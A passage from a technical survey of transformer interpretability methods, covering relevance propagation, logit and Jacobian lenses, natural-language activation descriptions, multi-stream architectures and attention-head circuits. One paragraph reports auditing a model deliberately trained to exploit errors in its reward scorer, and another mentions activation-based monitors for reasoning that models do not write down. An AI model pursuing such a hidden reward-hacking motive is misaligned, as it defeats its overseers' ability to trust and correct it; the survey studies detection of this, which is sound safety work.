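When Chefer and colleagues applied their combined score to the last attention layer alone, the first figure was 18.01, still better than rollout through every layer. Most of the improvement therefore came from better scores within a layer rather than from multiplying the layers together.

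The relevance scores account for the values and the feed-forward layers, and the gradient makes the map specific to a class. But setting negative entries to zero discards evidence against that class. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also argues that the result approximates a mean squared relevance, so it no longer divides the output into shares.

### Relevance rules for attention and normalisation

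The poor result for relevance propagation in that test reflects rules designed for other networks. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, identified two parts of the transformer that break the requirement that shares add up to the output. One is the attention head, which multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. The other is layer normalisation, which subtracts a mean and divides by the standard deviation. For gradient times input, they showed that

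$$\sum_iR(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\epsilon}\right)\sum_iR(y_i),$$

where $x$ is the input to the normalisation, $y$ its output and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling the input hardly changes the output, so the gradient in that direction is close to zero and nearly all the relevance disappears.

One correction to gradient times input treats the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalization as constants, and otherwise leaves the calculation unchanged. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to values of 5 and 10. The values contribute 4 and 2 to the output, so an output relevance of 6 is also split into 4 and 2.

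The team tested this by replacing every word in a text with an unknown-word token, then restoring the original words in order of relevance. The table shows the area under the curve for the probability of the correct class, where higher is better. The last column comes from a graph transformer that classifies handwritten digits divided into small regions.

| Method | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | Hateful tweets | Digits |
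|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.640 | 0.324 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.708 | 0.712 | 0.663 | 0.862 |
| Rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.659 | 0.358 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.762 | 0.426 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.942 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.942 |
| Constant standard deviation | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.947 |
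| Both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.948 |

Chefer and colleagues later introduced gradient-weighted attention, which drops the relevance scores. Most of the improvement over gradient times input comes from the normalisation rule, although the debate about explanation had focused on attention. This test, like others that remove words, relies on unnatural texts.

With the weights held constant, a token gets no credit for influencing where a head looks, just as the earlier rule for LSTMs gave none to a word that acted only through a gate. AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, removes this restriction. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, explain that it divides the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the value, then applies gradient times input to the softmax.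 If $e_s$ is the query-key score of position $s$ and $a_s$ its attention weight, this gives

$$R(e_s)=e_s\Big(R(a_s)-a_s\sum_uR(a_u)\Big).$$

In the example, the two weights receive 2 and 1 units of relevance, so the bracket is −0.4 for the first position and 0.4 for the second. The second position has the larger value, and more attention to it would raise the output.

The softmax rule does not preserve total relevance. Arras and colleagues justify this by noting that softmax has a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero, so part of the output cannot be attributed to any input. AttnLRP outperformed attention-based, gradient-based and earlier relevance methods in Achtibat and colleagues' tests, which included Llama 2, the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x7B and vision transformers.

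ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2023, divides the output score among all the layers. It traces the attention layers' shares back to tokens but leaves the feed-forward layers' shares assigned to those layers, so part of the score is not attributed to any token.

*Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier relevance methods for transformers ignored positional encoding, which also breaks conservation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies relevance rules to the individual operations that the software records during a forward pass, so a new architecture does not need its own implementation.

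UNPACK, the method introduced in *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), traces signed credit through attention and feed-forward layers without gradients. Chen and colleagues tested it on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Alice". In GPT-2 small, the correct name received the most credit in 97% of prompts. Any method that detects copying could achieve this, so they also compared the two mentions of "Bob". The first kept strong credit for predicting "Bob", while the second lost it. This fits earlier research, in which repeating a name triggers heads that suppress it. The difference disappeared when all the names were distinct. In models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, UNPACK's scores for links between parts predicted the effects of removing parts of the model. The basic version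 of UNPACK treats each query as fixed, so it explains why a head attended to one key over another but not where the query came from.

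## The residual stream and the methods its additions allow

Relevance methods trace credit backward through every operation in a transformer. The residual stream makes the output simpler to divide, because the final vector at each position is a sum with one term per layer.

In most current language models, each layer normalises a copy of the stream, processes the copy and adds the result to the original. This arrangement is called pre-norm. If $x_\ell$ is the stream at one position before layer $\ell$, then

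$$x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell+o_\ell, \qquad o_\ell=F_\ell(\mathrm{norm}(x_\ell)).$$

Here $F_\ell$ is an attention or feed-forward layer (an attention layer also uses the vectors at other positions). Substituting from the first layer to the last gives

$$x_L=x_0+o_0+o_1+\dots+o_{L-1},$$

where $x_0$ is the token's embedding, the vector it starts with. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so each head can have its own term.

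The equation is exact, but each term depends on the earlier ones because each layer computes its output from the sum so far. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (2026) separates these dependencies into paths from input to output, plus a remainder for what the paths do not capture. The number of paths grows at least exponentially with depth.

### Direct logit attribution

To predict the next word, the model compares the normalised final vector with a fixed vector $u_v$ for each word $v$ in its vocabulary. These fixed vectors are the rows of the unembedding matrix $W_U$, and the resulting scores are called logits. Many models normalise a vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries, $r(x)$. Leaving out some learned scaling factors, the logit of word $v$ is

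$$s_v=\frac{u_v\cdot x_L}{r(x_L)}=\frac{u_v\cdot x_0}{r(x_L)}+\sum_\ell\frac{u_v\cdot o_\ell}{r(x_L)}.$$

Direct logit attribution credits each layer with its term in this sum.

Suppose a model with two layers and a two-dimensional stream has to continue "The dogs near the house". Its unembedding vectors are (1, 1) for "bark", (1, −1) for "barks" and (−1, 0) for "door". The table shows the stream's vector at "house" at each stage and the logits that vector would give.

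| | Added | Stream | $r$ | bark | barks | door | Most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | door (71%) |
| After the first layer | (2, −2) | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | barks (84%) |
| After the second layer | (0, 8) | (1, 7) | 5 | 1.6 | −1.2 | −0.2 | bark (82%) |

In the final output, "bark" leads "barks" by 2.8. Direct logit attribution splits this lead into 0.4 from the embedding, −0.8 from the first layer and 3.2 from the second.

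These figures hold $r$ fixed at 5, but $r$ depends on the whole vector. Removing the second layer would reduce $r$ to 1 and leave "barks" ahead by 2, whereas subtracting the layer's 3.2 gives a lead of only 0.4. In real models, a few extremely large entries of the vector, called massive activations, can determine most of $r$.

The method also measures only direct effects. If an early head detects that "dogs" is plural and a later head uses this to raise the logit for "bark", the method attributes the whole effect to the later head. And if one layer adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, both look important even though they cancel out. Measuring a layer's total effect requires ablation or patching.

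The original transformer and BERT fit this picture less well because they use post-norm, which normalises the stream itself after every addition:

$$x_{\ell+1}=\mathrm{norm}(x_\ell+F_\ell(x_\ell)).$$

Every later normalisation rescales the earlier terms by an amount that depends on the input. For example, if each layer's output were as long as the stream and at right angles to it, each normalisation would divide their sum by about 1.41. After ten layers, the embedding's term would be 1/32 of its original size. An analyst can record all the scales for one input and still write the final vector as a sum, but must hold all of them fixed instead of just the last. Models that normalise only a layer's output before adding it keep the simple sum.

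### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the stream at an earlier layer:

$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x_\ell)).$$

The rows of the table above are logit lens readings, which show what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. The reading "barks" after the first layer is correct in that sense, but the second layer reverses it, so an intermediate reading does not determine the model's final prediction.

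The method also assumes that the stream represents words in the same way at every depth. This is plausible near the end, because each layer adds to the stream and few layers remain to change the vector. Early layers mostly supply information to other layers, and can write it along directions that the unembedding can't decode into meaningful words.

The tuned lens tries to correct for this with a linear map and a constant vector for each layer:

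$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell x_\ell+b_\ell)).$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring $p_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final prediction. But a map trained this way can learn to predict the final answer from early clues before the model has computed it.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared both lenses with one of their own on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before answering "red". The logit lens produced only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the first 58% of the network, then "Mars" and then "red" in the later layers. The tuned lens produced "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards and never ranked "Mars" first. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage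 over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

The tuned lens was still the best of the three at predicting the model's output from every layer. It is therefore useful for estimating how predictable the answer is at a given depth, but it is a poor guide to the intermediate steps.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, uses derivatives instead of training a map to match the output. For each layer, it averages the effect of a small change in the stream on the final stream:

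$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell x_\ell)).$$

The average covers 1,000 passages of text, all positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. At a single position, the final vector is $x_\ell$ plus the outputs of the later layers, so the derivative is the identity matrix plus the derivatives of those outputs. The logit lens keeps only the identity matrix. Averaging reduces the influence of how any one prompt uses a concept, so the result mostly reflects which words the vector tends to promote.

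On the Mars prompt, the J-lens produced "color", then "Mars", then "red". The team also assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The J-lens found these steps more reliably than the other lenses on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two. The effects of removing directions are better evidence than the readings alone. On the prompts that required several steps of reasoning, removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either other lens.

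In another test, the model had to copy an unrelated sentence while working out 3² − 2. The J-lens readings included "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", though neither word appeared in the output. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives an architectural reason to expect this. If a model computes (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down, it has to represent the 7 somewhere, and the stream is the bottleneck between layers. But this does not imply that the 7 lies along a direction associated with a word.

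Most of the stream apparently lies along other directions. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activations for prompts such as "Tell me about lightning", subtracted the average over other concepts, and split each resulting vector into a combination of 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part made up only 6% to 7% of the variance. When the model had to think of an item in a category and name it, swapping this part for another item's put the new item among the top five predictions in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, rescaled to the same strength, did so in 5%. The team concluded that the J-lens part is what the model can report, and compared it to a global workspace, which is a shared store in the brain according to one theory of consciousness.

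A concept's absence from the readings therefore doesn't show that the model lacks it. The model correctly continued one passage that required a verb in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the readings only when a question asked when the events happened. The lens also scores each token in the vocabulary separately, so "prompt injection" appears as two unrelated words, and a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are connected. Some readings make no sense, especially in the first third of the layers.

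Two revisions try to reduce this noise. *R-Lens* changes the backward pass to follow the rules of relevance propagation, so errors spread less. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to positions whose gradients corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and learns weights for the clusters that mostly serve to discard the bad ones. It also uses the R-Lens backward pass and filters out spurious words. In their preliminary tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either predecessor.

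It is unclear how far these results extend to small models. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and don't know how the structure depends on size, and the post *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2.

### Descriptions in words

A language model can also be trained to describe an activation in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this with two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser $V$, receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor $R$, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimises

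$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h-R(z)\|_2^2, \qquad z\sim V(h).$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two copies could invent a code, and some early runs did degenerate into garbled text. The team prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model and by penalising departures from normal text. Translating the descriptions into French, paraphrasing them or reordering their points made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning. The descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

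An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the team to suspect faulty training data. They confirmed this by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

Interventions gave more mixed results. While the model was writing a couplet that should end in "rabbit", the team changed the description to refer to a mouse. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the residual stream. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

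The team also tested auditing on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained, for an earlier study, to exploit known errors in the model that scored its responses. AI agents with a verbaliser could discover this motive without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the same model, which had learned about those errors from documents, so some of its success could come from that knowledge rather than from the activations.

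The main problem is that the descriptions can make false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more often true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check claims only against the input text, and there is no equivalent reference for checking claims about what the model is "thinking".

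A verbaliser also has more capacity than a linear lens to infer things the activation does not contain. It takes much more compute because it generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so covering a whole transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. A J-lens reading takes one additional matrix multiplication per layer.

Anthropic now gives such tools priority. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining a network's mechanisms, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Translating activations into text has proved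 more tractable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it in production, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Lenses and verbalisers need little from the architecture beyond one vector per position at a chosen depth, so researchers have also tried lenses on recurrent models and on transformers that repeat their layers.

### Several residual streams

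Hyper-connections remove even that condition by giving each position $n$ parallel streams. If $X_\ell$ is a matrix with one stream in each row, the update is

$$X_{\ell+1}=H_{\text{res}}X_\ell+H_{\text{post}}^\top F_\ell(H_{\text{pre}}X_\ell).$$

$H_{\text{pre}}$ combines the streams into one input vector for the layer, $H_{\text{post}}$ distributes the layer's output among the streams, and $H_{\text{res}}$ mixes the existing streams. The model learns how to compute these matrices, which differ between layers and can vary with the input. With a single stream and all three matrices set to 1, the equation becomes the ordinary residual update.

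A 2026 version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires the entries of $H_{\text{res}}$ to lie between 0 and 1 and each row and column to sum to one. This prevents repeated mixing from amplifying the streams, and it means that mixing doesn't change their total. If two streams hold 10 and 0 along some direction, and each keeps 70% of its value and passes 30% to the other, they then hold 7 and 3, which still total 10. The total across streams is therefore still the initial total plus each layer's output multiplied by the sum of that layer's $H_{\text{post}}$ entries. Direct logit attribution can use this total if the model adds its streams together before the unembedding. The sum for a single stream is more complicated, because each layer's contribution to it depends on all the later mixing matrices.

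In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained and released a model of this kind with 781 million parameters and four streams. They first measured how similar the streams were and found that, in the middle layers, they formed two groups, with similar contents within each group. The distinction between the groups faded towards the end of the network.

Similar streams may still differ in how much the model uses them, so the team ran the model normally, saved the streams and the mixing matrices, and then set two streams to zero at one layer. They kept the mixing matrices fixed, much as analysts often hold attention weights fixed. Next they restored one of the two streams and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

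$$\text{recovery}(+i,-j)=1-\frac{D(+i,-j)}{D(-i,-j)}.$$

$D$ is the KL divergence between the normal and altered predictions. The numerator comes from the run with stream $i$ restored and $j$ still missing, and the denominator from the run with both missing. The table gives the average over layers.

| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the first (%) | Recovery from restoring the second (%) |
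|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.40 | 58.69 |
| 0 and 2 | 80.61 | 74.78 |
| 0 and 3 | 71.14 | 66.45 |
| 1 and 2 | 58.47 | 81.10 |
| 1 and 3 | 66.56 | 82.42 |
| 2 and 3 | 72.80 | 71.51 |

Peng and colleagues describe streams 0 and 2 as largely redundant because restoring either one can repair most of the damage. They contrast this pair with streams 1 and 3, where restoring stream 3 helps 15.86 percentage points more than restoring stream 1. The difference between streams 0 and 1 is almost 26 points.

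Restoring one of two missing streams is the same as removing only the other, so the table compares the damage from one missing stream with the damage from two. By this comparison, stream 1 is the easiest to do without, because in every pair that included it, restoring the other stream undid more than 80% of the damage from removing both. Activation patching gave a broadly similar result, with streams 0 and 2 affecting predictions more than streams 1 and 3. These results come from one fairly small model, and setting a stream to zero gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

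The tools needed modest changes. For patching and ablation, the team had to specify a stream as well as a layer and a token. They also had to measure changes in the whole output distribution, because the model answered only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly and the usual test of correct answers was unstable. To use lenses or verbalisers, an analyst would also have to choose whether to apply them to one stream, all the streams together, or the combination that $H_{\text{pre}}$ passes to the next layer.

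Some other designs let a layer attend to the outputs of earlier layers. Each layer can then receive a different weighted average of those outputs, so a layer's input may not equal the previous layer's input plus one new term, even with a single vector per position.

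## Attention heads as units: where they look and what they copy

Direct logit attribution can show that a head raised a word's score, but not why the head attended to the token that supplied the word. To explain that, researchers had to study separately how a head computes its attention weights and what it copies.

### The two circuits of a head

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this separation by multiplying a head's weight matrices together. If $x_t$ is the residual stream at position $t$, and normalisation and constant terms are left out, the head's output is

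$$y_t=\sum_s a_{ts}\,W_{OV}\,x_s, \qquad a_{ts}=\mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{x_t^\top W_{QK}\,x_s}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

with $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$ and $W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K$. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from there. If an analyst records the attention weights and holds them fixed, the output becomes a linear function of the vectors $x_s$, which is much easier to study.

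Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that had one attention layer and no feed-forward layers. In such a small model, both circuits can be written as tables over the whole vocabulary, although a table for 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries. About 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly copied tokens.

The tables also explained some odd errors. A head that promotes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because neither of its circuits relates all three words. The QK circuit relates "keep" to "in" and "at", and the OV circuit relates "keep" to "mind" and "bay".

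With two layers, one head's output can affect another's attention. Suppose an earlier head (marked with a prime) copies information from position $u$ to position $s$. The later head's score for $s$, before scaling, then includes the term

$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\,\big(a'_{su}\,W'_{OV}\,x_u\big).$$

This is K-composition, because the earlier head's output changes a key. In Q-composition it changes a query. In V-composition it changes a value, so the later head copies the information onward.

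### Induction heads

K-composition lets a model continue a repeated sequence. For example, the text "red kite flew red" should continue with "kite". In the first layer, one head attends from each token to the token before it and copies that token's identity. The vector at "kite" then also contains the information that "red" came before it. The QK circuit of a second-layer head matches the current token, "red", with this information. In this example, a match has a scaled score of 4 and every other position has a score of 0.

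| | red | kite | flew | red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied by the first head | | after "red" | after "kite" | after "flew" |
| Score for the query at the last "red" | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The second head, called an induction head, copies "kite" through its OV circuit, which raises the word's logit. This mechanism also works for words that never appeared together in training.

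*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers. The paper measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction loss) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period. Some predictions became worse, as expected from induction. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice, the models wrongly predicted it again at "Mrs Potter".

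The timing alone doesn't establish the cause, because models might learn to combine layers in general during this period and gain several abilities at once. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the previous token's key:

$$k_s \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_s+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{s-1}.$$

The model learns $\alpha$ for each head. This makes the earlier head unnecessary, and one-layer models with the change developed in-context learning. Deeper models developed it sooner than they did without the change.

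The strongest evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning comes from ablations in small models without feed-forward layers, where removing these heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Ablations were not run on the largest models in the study, so the claim rests mainly on correlations there.

### The indirect-object circuit

Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a longer chain of heads in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object.

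"Interpretability in the Wild" used path patching to work backwards from the output. To find the heads that write the answer, an analyst replaces each head's output with its output on a sentence that has three different names and no repeats, and lets the change affect only the logits. The analyst then patches earlier heads in the same way, but lets the change affect only the queries of the heads already found. This identifies the heads that direct their attention, and the analyst continues tracing back towards the input.

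In the resulting circuit, early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the last token, where it changes the queries of heads called name movers. The name movers then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary". Other heads make the correct answer less likely. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) found that one of them, head 10 in layer 11, uses the inhibition signal from head 6 in layer 8, as the name movers do, but suppresses the name it attends to.

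A circuit traced over many sentences can hide differences between them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each sentence using ACC++. This method splits a head's $W_{QK}$ into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, and measures what every earlier component writes along each direction. It then removes the most influential of these signals until the head's attention to a chosen token falls below a threshold.

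GPT-2's circuits formed two groups, depending on whether the subject or the indirect object came first. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a name mover head (head 9 in layer 9) used that mark to find the name. When the indirect object came first, the same name mover relied on vaguer signs of parallel structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits were grouped by the wording of the sentence instead.

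A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals. In a statistical test, 63% of its descriptions for GPT-2 matched their signals better than chance, compared with 31% for the larger Gemma-2 2B. Finding the right heads doesn't fully explain a circuit, because the same head can respond to different information in similar sentences.

### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to show the computation behind a single output. The nodes are features from transcoders, which are sparse replacements for feed-forward layers, and an edge shows how strongly one feature influences a later one. To keep these influences linear, Anthropic held the attention weights fixed in the first graphs and added up the effects of all the heads.

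*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the features at the first "Sally" directly to the output. This edge showed that the model had copied the name, but not which heads had copied it or why they attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

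### Attention scores as products of features

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues addressed this by expanding the attention score. A sparse autoencoder writes the residual stream as a constant, a sum of features and an error:

$$x_t=b+\sum_i z_i(t)\,d_i+\epsilon_t.$$

Here $z_i(t)$ is the activation of feature $i$ at position $t$, and $d_i$ is its direction. Substituting this on both sides of the QK circuit gives

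$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\,x_s=\sum_{i,j}z_i(t)\,z_j(s)\,d_i^\top W_{QK}\,d_j+\text{terms with }b\text{ or }\epsilon.$$

Each term in the sum comes from one query-side feature and one key-side feature. The factor $d_i^\top W_{QK}d_j$ depends only on the weights, so an analyst can compute it once for every pair. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) used a related kind of dictionary and found that few pairs interact strongly.

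The expansion explains where a head attends. To show which heads matter for a given edge, the team also computed head loadings. For a source feature $i$ at position $s$ and a target feature $j$ at position $t$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$z_i(s)\,z_j(t)\;a^h_{ts}\;d_j^\top W^h_{OV}\,d_i.$$

The number of possible paths through attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge in the graph crosses only one attention layer. The drawbacks are that influences through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear and that a graph may describe only the prompt that produced it.

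For "Aunt Sally", the heads that copied the name responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The team removed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" from only the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings, which made up between 3% and 10% of all heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. The team needed to change so many heads partly because later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

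In the longer name "Aunt Mary Sue", the same heads made two matches. At the second "Mary", a feature for "Mary" matched a feature at "Sue" for the token after "Mary", and a feature for names of aunts and uncles matched the same feature at "Sue". The cross terms, which pair the query feature from one match with the key feature from the other, were small. If the two matches contribute 3 and 2 to the score and the cross terms contribute 0, no single pair of directions can produce all four values, so the QK circuit must use at least two pairs.

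In the multiple-choice case, the model had to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original graph showed only that the model had copied the letter B. The new analysis found heads that attend to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B, especially when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Weakening this feature at B and adding it to another option changed the answer. Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

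Head loadings were essential in a third case, in which the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. The team found "concordance" heads, which attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and "discordance" heads, which attend to it when the colour doesn't. They had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Mostly the same features at "banana" fed both answers, and the difference was mainly in which heads carried them. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

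### Heads across ordinary text

A head's role in one prompt may be a small part of what it does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool for examining heads across a large sample of text and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One early head was already known to help the model track line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also has two unrelated behaviours, attending from the end of a long word to its beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret", and from the last three digits of a year to the first digit. The head's queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each behaviour, which is good evidence that the head is polysemantic.

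Even this simple head was hard to describe completely. The tokeniser splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and the feature products suggested that the head handles them all. But when the team tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature products had shown this limit.

A head can be polysemantic without superposition. Its output has many dimensions, so it can write each behaviour along different directions. A neuron writes along a single direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. Luger and colleagues don't know whether this head uses different directions for its behaviours.

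Luger and colleagues also returned to a head from the multiple-choice circuit. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head also helped to label the sentiment of a text and to continue a dialogue, each time copying content that the model had marked as relevant. The features involved in each case were nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. They therefore suspect that the head has one broad function, although they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test.

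A third head attends to the item that doesn't belong. The team wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. The QK circuit explains why. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17, but the similarity between the country's query and those cities' keys is −0.47. The query's similarity to foreign cities' keys is close to zero.

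This head was much harder to recognise in ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied Zambian features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. This is K-composition again, which the attention map alone does not show.

### Behaviours that span several heads

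A single behaviour may be spread over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition, by analogy with features that share neurons. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this by reconstructing an attention layer from features that each move between tokens through a learned combination of heads. When they allowed only one head per feature, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret.

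Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, reached a similar conclusion from the weights of a 67-million-parameter model. They split each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original, and trained the pieces so that few would be needed for any given input. The pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads.

These results show that descriptions are simpler when they can combine heads. Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires a behaviour to be hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several are viewed together. They knew of no confirmed example in a real large language model.

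Low-rank sparse attention tries to recover such behaviours by replacing a layer's heads with thousands of narrower ones. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained the replacement to predict the original layer's output:

$$\hat y_t=\sum_{h\in\text{top }K}z^h_t\,w^h_O, \qquad z^h_t=\sum_s a^h_{ts}\,(w^h_V\cdot x_s).$$

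Each new head reads one direction, $w_V$, and writes one direction, $w_O$. Only the $K$ most active heads contribute at each token. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 new heads replaced the 32 original heads in each layer, with 128 active at a time.

Some of the new heads have very specific functions. For "36+62=", three heads carried information about the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. In Pythia-160M, about half of the new heads corresponded mainly to one original head, a quarter to two, and the rest to three or more. Elsewhere in the paper, He and colleagues put the share spanning several heads at only 25%.

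The method simplifies what heads copy more than where they look. When He and colleagues gave the new QK circuits fewer dimensions than the originals, accuracy fell sharply, so they kept the full number of dimensions and had groups of new heads share a QK circuit. Luger and colleagues add that limiting each head to one output direction splits a broad behaviour such as induction into many pieces.

Most of the new heads were also never active. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) trace this problem to the architecture in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. Attention outputs effectively occupy only about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for feed-forward layers, so many randomly initialised features point in directions the layer hardly uses. Initialising the features within the used directions reduced the share of inactive features in a million-feature sparse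 autoencoder from 87% to below 1%.

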